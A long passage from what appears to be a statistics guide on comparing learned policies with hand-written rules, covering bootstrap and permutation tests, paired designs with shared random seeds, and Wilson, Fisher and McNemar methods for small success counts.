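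A bootstrap that resamples episodes instead of runs makes the same mistake as counting episodes as runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends the bootstrap as the default only if the researcher resamples whole seeds or runs. In simulations from *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), intervals built by resampling only individual attempts at each task contained the true score of the whole test suite 17% of the time. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) simulated a comparison of two training methods in which the bootstrap resampled test items but kept the trained models fixed. With an SD of 0.01 between seeds, coverage stayed near 53% however many runs the researcher averaged.

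Resampling whole seeds doesn't help much if there are only three. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) resamples three training seeds and then the test items within each, and reports that all three of its intervals exclude zero, with a warning that the coverage is approximate. The lowest of three seeds makes up an entire resample one time in 27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end. The same is true of the highest seed, so apart from noise from the test items, the interval runs from the worst seed to the best. If all three seeds favour the new method, the interval will almost always exclude zero, and three seeds will agree in direction a quarter of the time when there is no difference. The paper is right that its strongest evidence is the agreement in direction across all nine combinations of seed and environment.

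### Shuffling labels and comparing ranks

A permutation test calculates how often a gap this large would arise if the labels "learned" and "rule" made no difference. It pools the twenty scores, splits them into two groups of ten in all 184,756 possible ways and measures the gap each time. About 17,000 of these splits produce a gap of at least 4 points in either direction, which gives p = 0.09, close to Welch's 0.08.

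The test makes no assumption about the shape of the scores. Its starting hypothesis is that the runs are exchangeable between the two methods, as *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) puts it, which means that both methods have the same distribution of scores and not merely the same mean. A learned policy that has the rule's mean but a different spread breaks that hypothesis, although with equal numbers of runs the test is usually not very sensitive to this. (AdaStop's label shuffling is a version of this test.)

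The number of possible regroupings limits how small the p-value can be. Six scores can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and swapping the groups in the most extreme split gives a gap of the same size, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/20 = 0.1. Three runs per arm therefore can't reach significance at the 5% level, however large the gap. The smallest possible p-value is 0.029 with four runs per arm and 0.008 with five.

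*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a study of safe reinforcement learning, shows this limit. It used one-sided tests with directions fixed in advance, but with three seeds per method the p-values still could not go below 0.05. Using five seeds for the main method and three for each rival lowered the limit to 1/56, or about 0.018.

The rank test (Mann–Whitney or Wilcoxon rank-sum) replaces the scores with their ranks and measures how far the probability of superiority, 0.735 here, is from one half. The p-value is 0.08.

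In general, the rank test assesses whether a run of one method tends to beat a run of the other. Researchers often describe it as a comparison of medians, which is true only if the two distributions have the same shape. The difference matters for controllers because, with a hundred runs per arm, the test would nearly always favor the method that collapses in 5% of training runs over the rule, even though the method's true mean is slightly lower.

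*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) uses the rank test because some of its training runs crashed early and left a long tail of low scores. The test copes with such tails because each crashed run takes only one of the lowest ranks, however low its score.

When both methods' scores have the same skewed shape, the rank test can be more sensitive than Welch's. In the 2019 simulations by Colas and colleagues, with ten runs per method and log-normal scores, the rank test detected a shift of one standard deviation 77% of the time, compared with 65% for Welch's test.

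### One algorithm against itself

The most direct way to check a test's false positive rate is to give it two samples from the same source. In their 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues compared two groups of five DDPG runs, which they first presented as different algorithms. The comparison gave p = 0.031, the 95% intervals barely overlapped, and the bootstrap interval for the difference, 259 to 1,564 points, excluded zero.

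A correct test at the 5% level finds a difference in about one of every twenty comparisons between identical algorithms, so a single false positive doesn't show that a test is faulty. "How Many Random Seeds?" (Colas et al., 2018) measured the false positive rate using 42 runs of one DDPG variant. The experiment drew two random groups of N runs, tested them against each other and repeated this 1,000 times for each N from 2 to 21. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found a difference about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate, while Welch's test did so slightly more than 5% of the time. The paper advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

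Welch's test and the bootstrap also gave different results on the tutorial's five-seed pilot. The difference was not significant under Welch's test, and the published means and SDs imply an interval from about −365 to 3,130, but the bootstrap interval excluded zero.

For their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues tested six methods on simulated scores with normal, lopsided and two-peaked distributions, and on 192 real runs each of SAC and TD3. They shifted each pair of distributions to have the same centre, so that every detected difference was a false positive. The main results were:

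- The bootstrap had a very high false positive rate unless there were more than about 40 runs per arm.
- Rank tests went wrong when the two distributions had different shapes. When one was lopsided and the other symmetric, more runs made the error worse, because the test was detecting a real difference in shape.
- Welch's test was the most robust, but its rate still rose to about 10% when it compared a normal distribution with a more variable, lopsided one, even in large samples.
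- On the real SAC and TD3 scores, only a variant of the rank test showed a small increase.

The third result is the most relevant to comparing a learned policy with a rule. When two methods have similarly skewed results, the skewness in their means largely cancels in the difference. It doesn't cancel this way when the learned policy fails occasionally and the rule doesn't.

The guide recommends Welch's test and suggests a 1% threshold when in doubt, to keep the real false positive rate below 5%. With ten runs, the stricter threshold raises the smallest significant gap from 0.94 to 1.29 SDs and lowers the power to detect a true gap of 1.32 SDs from 80% to about 54%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also favors Welch's test, in a different field, and adds that no test can correct for a sample that doesn't represent the intended population.

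The guide also warns against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, but the problem is probably more with its program than with the method. In its table for normal scores, the permutation test detects a gap of half an SD 30% of the time with two runs per arm. Four scores split into two pairs in only six ways, so the smallest correct p-value is 1/3, and the test should never find a difference. We would expect a rate near 30% from a program that ignored ties and rejected whenever the real grouping had the largest gap. With five or ten runs per arm, the permutation test and the t-test have almost identical power in the same table.

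### Why experts disagree about the bootstrap

Colas and colleagues say not to use the bootstrap test with fewer than 50 runs. Patterson and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals as the default for most comparisons, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend them for benchmarks with 3 to 10 runs per task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them "often more robust", especially for scores that combine several tasks.

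Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the number of tasks. Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap, which resamples each game's runs separately, then computes one score across all the games. With ten runs on a single task, the SD has nine degrees of freedom, but with ten runs on each of 26 games, the overall score draws on 26 × 9 = 234 if the games have similar spreads, so using 1.96 is harmless. Skewed scores in individual games also tend to average out.

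Dividing by n instead of n − 1 narrows the interval within every game, and pooling doesn't correct this, no matter how many games there are. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval would contain the true mean if all scores were normal. The t interval would contain it 95% of the time in every row.

| Runs per task | Mean ± 1.96 SE, one task | Percentile bootstrap, one task | Percentile bootstrap, mean of 26 tasks |
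|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | 88% | 84% | 92% |
| 10 | 92% | 90% | 94% |
| 20 | 94% | 93% | 94% |

Agarwal and colleagues found much the same pattern in real scores. They trained one algorithm, DER, 200 times on each of the 26 Atari games, drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs and counted how often the intervals contained the average of all 200. For the overall scores, 5 to 10 runs per game were enough to bring coverage close to 95%, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow. Intervals for the mean score on a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and in many games coverage was still below 95% at 30.

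On a single task, Agarwal and colleagues largely agree with Colas and colleagues, whose 2018 tutorial set the minimum at 20 runs. The later minimum of 50 is strict. With normal scores, the bootstrap's false positive rate when testing for a difference should be about 12% with five runs per arm, 8% with ten, 6.4% with twenty and 5.5% with fifty. A researcher could reasonably accept the 6.4% rate at twenty runs, since Welch's test can reach 10% on skewed scores.

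Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests altogether, because a yes-or-no verdict is easy to misread. They use intervals to show which effects are compatible with the data, so an interval that is slightly too narrow is a small defect. But Colas and colleagues need a yes-or-no verdict, so an error rate of 8% instead of 5% is a failure for their purpose.

Patterson and colleagues' advice is harder to reconcile with the others' because it covers single tasks. They suggest starting with the bootstrap and switching to the t interval once a plot of the scores suggests that a normal curve is reasonable. They caution that the bootstrap needs more data to give tight intervals, but at ten runs its interval is too narrow, as in their own PuddleWorld example, where it missed the true mean. Their advice works much better at 30 runs, where the percentile bootstrap interval is only 6% narrower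 than the t interval.

Similar evidence comes from *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), which compared interval methods for the average accuracy of programs that outline organs and other structures in scans. With ten cases, the t interval had significantly better coverage than all three bootstrap methods on every accuracy measure. Beyond 50 cases, the differences were very small. One of the bootstrap methods was the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, which adjusts for skewness and which some guides prefer to the percentile bootstrap. Agarwal and colleagues found BCa less effective than the percentile method with few runs.

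Most comparisons of a learned policy with a rule involve one junction, one building or one robot, so they can't pool runs across tasks. For these, Welch's interval is the better default at ten runs per arm, and the bootstrap t is a sensible check if the scores look skewed. A study with four road networks can benefit somewhat from pooling. With ten runs on each network, a percentile bootstrap interval for the average across all four would have about 93% coverage if the scores were normal. However, that interval describes only the four-network average, and an engineer responsible for one network still has only ten runs from it.

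The choice of interval or test matters less than the failures that ten runs can miss. The learned method that collapses in 5% of training runs has a slightly lower true mean than the rule, but Welch's test would show a significant advantage for it in about a quarter of ten-run studies, and the percentile bootstrap would do so in about 30%. A permutation test would do about as badly as Welch's because it only rearranges the observed scores.

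## What is gained by giving both policies the same random conditions?

Both controllers faced the same scenario seed in each run, so their scores can be compared within runs. For the invented data, analyzing these differences gives an interval of 2.8 to 5.2 points. Welch's interval, which treats the two controllers' scores as unrelated, is −0.6 to 8.6 points for the same twenty scores.

Giving both policies the same random draws makes the comparison a paired design. People who work with simulations call this technique common random numbers.

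### The variance of a paired difference

Let A be the learned policy's score in a run, B the rule's score and D = A − B. The distance of D from its mean is A's distance from its mean minus B's. Squaring that and averaging over runs gives

$$\text{Var}(D) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where r is the correlation between the two controllers' scores. If the scenarios are unrelated, r is zero and the variances simply add, as in Welch's method. A positive r makes the variance smaller. When the two SDs are equal, the formula becomes 2σ²(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth.

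In the invented data, r is 0.955. The variances are 27.33 and 20.00, and the last term is 44.67, so the variance of the differences is 2.67. Their SD is therefore 1.63, the same value calculated directly from the ten differences for the paired d.

In the paired analysis, the standard error of the mean difference is 1.63/√10 = 0.52 points, compared with 2.18 in the unpaired analysis. With nine degrees of freedom, the 95% interval is 4 ± 2.262 × 0.52, or 2.8 to 5.2. The paired t-test gives p = 0.00003 instead of 0.08. The estimated gap is still 4 points, but the smallest gap that would have been significant falls from 4.6 points to 1.2.

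Without pairing, the variance of a difference would be 47.33, which is 17.75 times the paired variance of 2.67. Ten pairs therefore estimate the gap as precisely as about 177 independent runs per arm. (The shortcut of dividing the number of runs by 1 − r gives about 222, because it assumes equal SDs.) The 177 is a rough estimate, because ten pairs are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.82 to 0.99, which makes them equivalent to between 50 and several hundred independent runs per arm.

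The paired runs are enough to estimate the gain from shared random numbers, because sharing a scenario doesn't change how much either controller's own scores vary. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), a study of simulated factories and call centres, cites a textbook view that the gain can be measured only by rerunning the simulation without the shared numbers, which seems too strict.

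### The sign-flip test

Unlike the paired t-test, the sign-flip test doesn't assume that the differences follow a normal curve. If the two controllers were equivalent, their labels within a run would be interchangeable, so each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Ten differences have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of signs. The test computes the mean difference under every pattern and counts how many of these means are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

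All ten invented differences are positive, so of the 1,024 possible sign combinations, only all positive and all negative give a mean of at least 4 in absolute value. The p-value is therefore 2/1,024, or about 0.002. Any ten differences of the same sign give this value, whether they are all 0.1 or all 100.

The sign-flip test is exact if reversing the sign of any difference leaves the joint distribution of the differences unchanged (*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, 2026). Its false positive rate then can't exceed the chosen level at any sample size. With n pairs there are only 2ⁿ sign patterns, so the p-value can't fall below 2/2ⁿ.

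| Runs per arm | Smallest p, sign-flip test on pairs | Smallest p, label shuffling on unpaired runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |

A two-sided sign-flip test on five pairs can never reach significance at the 5% level, however large and consistent the gap. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) had this limit because it used five random splits of its data. One method beat another by 0.057 on a standard accuracy score, with p = 0.0625, so the paper does not claim significance at the 5% level.

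With three pairs, even the t interval is very wide. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), three training seeds gave differences of 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. All three are positive, but the paired t interval runs from −0.023 to 0.069 and the sign-flip test gives p = 0.25.

The protocol in *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) is deliberately cautious. It counts an improvement as significant only if a bootstrap interval for the paired differences excludes zero and a sign-flip test gives p below 0.05. With five or fewer seeds, the sign-flip test practically never gives a p-value that low, so a group that follows the protocol has to run at least six.

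### What sharing scenarios cannot cancel

A learned policy's score varies with both its training and its scenario, and sharing a scenario seed removes only the scenario's part of the variation. Sakib (2026) works this out in *Luck Is Not Skill* for language-model agents whose tools sometimes fail at random. The variance of the difference between two attempts' rewards is twice the sum of an environment part and a policy part if the attempts face separate random failures, but only twice the policy part if they face the same ones. The policy part includes any interaction between policy and environment, since one attempt may recover from a failure that makes the other fail.

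The differences in the invented data therefore help estimate the variation due to training. Subtracting the rule's variance from the learned policy's gave a training SD of about 2.7 points, which was little better than a guess. If both controllers respond identically to each scenario, the SD of the differences, 1.6 points, is a more direct estimate.

Testing each run on more episodes also reduces scenario noise, so pairing then adds less. The table compares a learned method with a fixed rule, using the SDs from the earlier worked example, 4 points for training and 20 for single episodes. It assumes both controllers respond to each episode in the same way.

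| Test episodes per run | Variance of the difference, separate scenarios | Variance, shared scenarios | Independent runs per arm that match ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 816 | 16 | 510 |
| 10 | 96 | 16 | 60 |
| 100 | 24 | 16 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 16.08 | 16 | 10 |

Pairing helps a lot when each run has one test episode and very little when each has 10,000. The training variance is 16 in every row, and only more training runs reduce its effect on the mean.

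Pairing doesn't protect against rare failures, and it can make them more misleading. The method that collapses in 5% of training runs has a slightly lower true mean than the rule, but Welch's test finds it significantly better in about a quarter of ten-run studies. If its other runs behave like the invented ones, a paired test would find it significantly better in about 60% of studies, because it would detect the apparent 4-point advantage nearly every time the ten runs include no collapse. The sign-flip test's guarantee doesn't apply here, because differences that are usually +4 and occasionally −80 are not symmetric around zero.

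The experimenter should run both policies in a pair on the same scenario and draw a new scenario for each pair. If all ten runs used one scenario seed, the differences might be very consistent, but they would describe only that scenario.

### Twenty-two shared seeds in a simulated economy

Researchers comparing two learned policies can use the same random seed in training as well as the same test scenario. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) used the same seed for the starting state, the environment's randomness and the learning itself in both versions of a training method. Both versions trained a government to set taxes by reinforcement learning in a simulated economy of 100 households, but only one let it also learn to pay a universal basic income.

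Sharma trained the versions with and without the basic income on the same 22 seeds under each of three objectives, which were raising output (GDP), reducing inequality, and a mixture of the two. Sharma measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Across seeds, the correlation between the two versions' output per head was 0.92 under the output objective, 0.95 under the inequality objective and 0.99 under the mixture. The correlations for wealth inequality were lower.

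| Training objective | Correlation, wealth Gini | Change in wealth Gini | Paired 95% interval | Unpaired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.68 | −0.024 | −0.054 to 0.006 | −0.075 to 0.027 |
| Inequality | 0.91 | −0.034 | −0.049 to −0.019 | −0.081 to 0.013 |
| Mixture | 0.96 | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |

Both intervals in each row come from the same 44 runs, so they differ only in whether the analysis uses the pairing. Under the inequality and mixture objectives, the interval for the fall in wealth inequality excludes zero only in the paired analysis.

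The evidence on income inequality is weaker. Under the mixture objective, the paired interval runs from −0.044 to −0.000, which barely excludes zero. Under the inequality objective, the estimated change in income inequality is +0.002, with a paired interval of −0.021 to 0.026, although Sharma writes that the basic income reduced both kinds of inequality under both objectives.

Sharma argues that the correlations are high because training settles into one of a few distinct tax regimes, and the seed largely determines which one. In this account, adding a basic income shifts the policy slightly within the same regime. In support of this, the typical gap in output per head between the two versions on the same seed was only 6 to 15% of the variation between seeds.

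A hand-written rule is not trained, so it cannot be correlated with a learned policy through shared training. The two controllers may also behave quite differently. *DC-Ada* (2026), a method for adapting teams of robots, compares each controller with a slightly altered copy of itself under the same random conditions, which should give positive covariance because the two behave alike. A thermostat rule and a neural network may have little in common except the weather they are tested in. Sharma's correlations are therefore a poor guide to the correlation between such a pair.

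### When the same seed gives different conditions

Two controllers given the same seed can still face different scenarios. A typical random number generator produces a fixed sequence from each seed, and each request takes the next number. If one controller's run makes an extra request, every later event in that run gets a different number from the same event in the other run.

Patterson and colleagues describe how two reinforcement learning agents can share a seed and still face different conditions. Suppose a researcher compares two neural networks of different sizes on PuddleWorld and sets one global seed for the whole program. The larger network uses more random numbers for its initial weights, so the generators in the two runs are at different points in the sequence when the environment picks a starting position. The agents then start in different places and receive very different data.

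This problem is even more likely when comparing a learned policy with a rule, because a learned policy may use random numbers to choose its actions, while a threshold rule uses none. If the traffic simulator draws its arrivals from the same random sequence as the policy, the two controllers face different cars from the first decision onwards.

Patterson and colleagues recommend giving the environment and the agent separate random states, each with its own seed. The policy can then draw more or fewer random numbers without changing which cars arrive.

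Separate streams may not be enough if the controller's actions change what happens in the simulator. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives an example from epidemic models. The program draws one number to decide whether person 1 becomes infected and, only if so, a second for the incubation time. The next number decides whether person 2 becomes infected. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program skips the incubation draw and person 2 receives a different number, although person 2's risk has not changed. Putting infections and incubation times in separate streams fixes this case, but one event can still change which numbers later events of the same kind receive.

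Buffalo and colleagues solve this by computing each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2", so the order of events no longer matters. In a traffic simulator, the label might be "reaction time, 40th car from the north". The modeller has to decide what counts as the same event in both simulations. Giving the same number to the 40th car makes a different comparison from giving it to whichever car is first in the queue at 8:05.

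They also suggest checking their epidemic models with a placebo vaccine, which adds random draws but protects nobody. If the results change, the random numbers are out of step. An engineer can similarly add a few unused random draws to the rule's code and check that its score on a given scenario seed stays the same.

Broken pairing doesn't bias the comparison of means, because each policy still faces a fair sample of conditions. It does reduce or eliminate the gain in precision, and a paired analysis may then be slightly worse than an unpaired one.

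### Weak correlation and lost degrees of freedom

When the two policies' results are uncorrelated, pairing gives the same variance for the estimated difference as independent runs, but the confidence interval is typically about 8% wider. Ten pairs give nine degrees of freedom for estimating the SD of the differences, whereas two independent groups of ten give 18, so the t multiplier rises from 2.101 to 2.262. Sharma describes the two designs as equivalent in this case, without loss of efficiency, which is true of the variance but not quite of the interval.

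With ten runs, pairing narrows the interval if the correlation is above about 0.14. The threshold rises to about 0.31 with five runs and 0.58 with three. The degrees of freedom lost by pairing hardly matter for the invented data, although they explain why about 135 independent runs per arm, rather than 177, would match the paired interval's width.

Sharing random conditions makes the comparison less precise if the two policies' results are negatively correlated. This could happen if one traffic controller does well when most cars come from the north and the other when most come from the east. With a correlation of −0.3 and equal SDs, the variance of the difference is 30% larger than for independent runs. An ordinary t-test that ignores the pairing would then give false positives about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

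The experimenter should therefore choose the analysis based on the experimental design, before seeing the scores. Running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value raises the false positive rate.

Colas and colleagues treat the two groups of runs as independent samples in both of their guides, and Sharma describes this as the usual practice. This probably loses little statistical power in the guides' examples, where two learning algorithms train on a simulated robot and most of the variation seems to come from training. Two different algorithms use the same seed in different ways, so matching seeds might produce almost no correlation between their results. An unpaired analysis loses much more power when test conditions such as traffic demand or weather vary a lot and affect both controllers similarly.

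### Three hundred shared scenarios and five training runs

In their expressway study, He and colleagues matched conditions unusually carefully. They gave all methods the same random disturbances in each run and used the same standard ramp controller during the warm-up. The program then copied the simulator's complete state, including its random number generator, so that each method took over from the same starting point.

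Because the methods faced the same scenarios, the researchers could subtract their results scenario by scenario. To get an interval for their method's margin over its closest rival, they resampled these paired differences 10,000 times, separately within three groups of 100 scenarios. They did the same for a weaker version of their method that judged each decision only by its immediate effect. The full method's advantage over this version was 307 vehicles, with an interval of 199 to 404.

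These intervals leave out training variation because every resample uses the same five trained policies. Any good or bad luck in their training shifts the centre of the interval without widening it. Using 30,000 scenarios instead of 300 would make the interval about a tenth as wide, but the five policies would be no more representative.

Across training runs, He and colleagues claim only the direction of the difference, not how large it is. Their method beat each main rival in all five runs, but it beat the weaker version of itself on throughput in only four. On a two-sided sign test, five wins out of five give p = 0.0625 and four out of five give p = 0.375.

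They write that five seeds are too few to put an interval on this component. Five differences are enough to compute a paired t interval, although it relies heavily on the differences being normally distributed. The published figures also imply a minimum width for that interval. If five differences average 307 vehicles and one of them is negative, their SD must be at least 171. The interval therefore runs from about 94 to 520 at its narrowest, twice as wide as the interval from resampling scenarios.

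By the same figures, matching the conditions gained nothing in this comparison. The two arms' scores have SDs of 84.5 and 136.4 vehicles, so with no correlation the differences would have an SD of about 160. An SD of 171 or more requires a correlation of about −0.16 or lower, which could easily be chance with five runs. Averaging each score over 300 scenarios had already removed most of the scenario noise, and the two arms' training runs were not matched.

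## What can ten trials show when each one only succeeds or fails?

Many robot tests record only success or failure, such as whether a gripper put a carrot on a plate or a walking robot reached its goal without falling. Researchers often score robots this way because a finer reward is hard to define for a physical task, as Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* Most of these evaluations have only 10 to 60 trials per setting because a person usually has to reset the scene after each trial. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands. Of the 39 that gave a number of real-robot trials for each success rate, 16 used ten, the most common number. Another 19 tested on a real robot but didn't give the number of trials.

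A trial here is one test episode that passes or fails. Ten trials of a single trained policy can provide evidence only about that policy's success rate. If each trial uses a newly trained policy, the same arithmetic applies to the average success rate of policies the training method produces.

Mean ± SD is a poor summary of trials that only succeed or fail, as it is of other all-or-nothing scores. The SD adds no information beyond the mean, because every policy that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials has an SD of 0.42.

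### The Wilson interval

A success count needs an interval of its own, and the usual choice at this sample size is the Wilson interval. For any candidate true rate p, the observed proportion has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). Wilson's method keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed proportion. With p̂ for the observed proportion, n for the number of trials and z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

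$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 8 successes in 10, the centre is 0.72 and the half-width is 0.23, so the interval runs from 49% to 94%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the intervals for all eleven possible scores out of ten. The last column of the table below comes from Fisher's exact test, which compares two counts.

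| Successes in 10 | 95% Wilson interval | Highest rival score, out of 10, that is significantly lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 28% | none |
| 1 | 2% to 40% | none |
| 2 | 6% to 51% | none |
| 3 | 11% to 60% | none |
| 4 | 17% to 69% | none |
| 5 | 24% to 76% | 0 |
| 6 | 31% to 83% | 0 |
| 7 | 40% to 89% | 1 |
| 8 | 49% to 94% | 2 |
| 9 | 60% to 98% | 3 |
| 10 | 72% to 100% | 5 |

A policy that succeeds in all ten trials may still have a true failure rate above 25%, and one that never succeeds may have a true success rate as high as 28%. A policy with a true success rate of 90% will succeed in all ten trials about 35% of the time.

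The simpler interval, p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable with ten trials because it calculates the standard error from the observed proportion, p̂. It gives 71% to 109% for 9 out of 10, and an interval of zero width at 100% for 10 out of 10. *VoLo* (2026), a study of long robot tasks, cites a rule of thumb that this interval needs np̂(1−p̂) to be at least 5, but with ten trials it can't exceed 2.5.

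The 95% Wilson interval is approximate. With ten trials and a true success rate of 98.5%, it contains the true rate only 86% of the time. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is wider, at 19% to 81% for 5 successes out of 10 and 69% to 100% for 10 out of 10.

### Comparing two success counts

Suppose the learned policy succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and the rule in 5 of 10. Fisher's exact test holds the total at 13 successes and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly. There are 77,520 ways to choose which 13 of the 20 trials succeeded. The learned policy gets 8 or more successes in 13,560 of them, and the rule does in another 13,560. The p-value is therefore 27,120/77,520 = 0.35, so a gap of 30 percentage points is far from significant with ten trials each.

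If one policy succeeds in all ten trials, the difference is significant at the 5% level only if the other succeeds in five or fewer. If the other succeeds in six, p is 0.09. Requiring that the Wilson intervals not overlap is stricter, since the intervals for ten and five successes overlap even though the test gives p = 0.03.

Fisher's test is conservative with samples this small. With ten trials each, if both true success rates are 50%, it finds a significant difference only 1.3% of the time, rather than the nominal 5%. If the true rates are 80% and 50%, it detects the difference only about 13% of the time.

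Je-Gal and colleagues tested a system of language models that turns a written task description into a complete training set-up. A trial succeeded if the policy trained in that set-up met a target. On the four harder tasks, their system succeeded in 9, 9, 4 and 4 of ten trials, while the best rival succeeded in 4, 3, 1 and 0. Fisher's test gives p-values of 0.06, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.09, so only the second difference is significant by itself at the 5% level.

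Combining results across tasks can give much stronger evidence than a single task does. Across the study's five tasks, the system succeeded 36 times in 50 and Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, 13 times. A test that compares the two within each task and then combines the differences gives p far below 0.001. *SHAPE* (2026), a study of robot hands, uses an exact test of this kind, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test stratified by task. This kind of test can show whether one system is better over the set of tasks, but not which tasks it is better on.

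Larger samples can show differences that ten trials might miss. *Reinforcement learning enabled turnkey soliton generation in a 4H-SiC microresonator* (2026) describes a controller trained to start a soliton, a light pulse that keeps its shape, in a tiny ring on a chip. The best hand-written rule succeeded in 82 of 100 trials, with a Wilson interval of 73% to 88%. The learned controller's interval starts at 93%. The intervals don't overlap, which is a strict criterion, so this is strong evidence that the learned controller is better. With ten trials each, the same two controllers might well have scored 10 and 8, for which p is 0.47.

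### The trials that small gaps need

In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) estimate that separating a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. The earlier formula for the number of runs, 15.7σ²/Δ², gives about 357, since a pass/fail score has a variance of p(1−p), or 0.2275 at the midpoint of 65%, and Δ is 0.1. Separating 50% from 70% takes about 93 trials per policy, and 50% from 80% about 39.

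These counts assume independent trials. Twenty trials in one afternoon share the same lighting, camera position and wear on the gripper, so they carry less information than twenty spread over several sessions.

With 20 trials, one extra success raises the observed success rate by five percentage points. *UniW(A)M* (2026) reports 20 trials per robot task and warns against treating small differences as stable rankings. It also does not pool its three tasks into 60 trials with one common success rate, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

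### Ten episodes on each of 120 tasks

Simulated benchmarks often spread their trials over many tasks. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) built *RoboLab*, a set of 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks for policies trained on real-robot data, and ran each policy ten times per task. They report results for the whole benchmark and for groups of tasks because ten runs are too few to support claims about a single task. They estimate that the 95% interval for one task is about ±30 percentage points near a 50% success rate and ±19 near 90%.

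The overall rates are far more precise. The best policy succeeded in 28.0% of its 1,200 episodes and the next best in 15.5%. The best policy's rate has an uncertainty of about ±2.5 points from the episodes alone, so the ranking of these two on these tasks is secure.

Yang and colleagues recommend at least 100 episodes per task for claims about single tasks or for differences below 10 points. With 100 episodes, the interval for one success rate near 50% is about ±10 points, which is reasonable for reporting a rate. But 100 episodes per policy are too few to detect differences below 10 points reliably, because a test would detect even a true gap between 60% and 70% only about a third of the time.

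*HandsOn* (2026), a benchmark of robot-hand tasks, also uses ten trials per task and recorded 29 successes in 660. It computes its intervals by redrawing ten outcomes for each task at that task's observed success rate. A task with no successes scores 0 in every redraw and adds nothing to the width of the interval, although its true rate could be as high as 28%. *HandsOn* warns that 0 out of 10 doesn't imply a zero chance of success, but its intervals can't reflect this.

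### Matched trials and McNemar's test

If both policies face the same starting conditions, their outcomes come in pairs. McNemar's test ignores the pairs in which both succeeded or both failed, since these say nothing about which policy is better. Let b be the number of pairs that only one policy solved and c the number that only the other solved. If the policies are equally good, each of these pairs is like a coin toss, and the exact p-value is

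$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\,2^{-(b+c)}$$

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *LEAF*, a benchmark in which language models control a simulated robot arm. Each of its 40 tasks contains a hidden trap, such as a transparent lid over a box, and comes in three versions, for 120 instances in total. The researchers guided the same model with either LEAF-Lite, a short list of written rules, or RPent, a more elaborate program. Within three attempts, the model solved 108 instances with LEAF-Lite and 101 with RPent.

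LEAF-Lite solved eight instances that RPent did not, and RPent solved one that LEAF-Lite did not, so the two-sided exact McNemar test gives p = 2 × (1 + 9)/512 = 0.039. Fisher's test on the totals solved, 108 and 101, ignores the matching and gives about 0.25.

The p-value of 0.039 is weaker evidence than it looks. Xie and colleagues point out that they did not adjust it for other comparisons, and that it ignores the dependence among the three versions of a task. The eight wins could come from as few as three tasks, and winning three tasks out of three gives p = 0.25. The wins also count success within three attempts, while the benchmark's main measure is success on the first, where the totals were 63 and 58. LEAF-Lite's rules came from an analysis of failures on the same 40 tasks, which may also favour it.

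One remedy for dependence between episodes of the same task is to resample whole tasks. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) tests web-browsing agents on 11 tasks with five seeds each, which gives 55 matched episodes. Alongside McNemar's test, it computes a bootstrap interval by resampling the 11 tasks, and it calls an agent better only if that interval excludes zero.

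Matching the trials helps little when there are only ten. If the learned policy succeeds in 8 and the rule in 5, the most favourable pattern is that the learned policy wins three pairs and loses none, which gives p = 0.25 in the exact McNemar test. Even with 10 successes against 5, it wins five pairs and loses none, and p = 0.0625, which is higher than the 0.03 from Fisher's test. The McNemar test needs at least six pairs on which the policies differ to reach p < 0.05.

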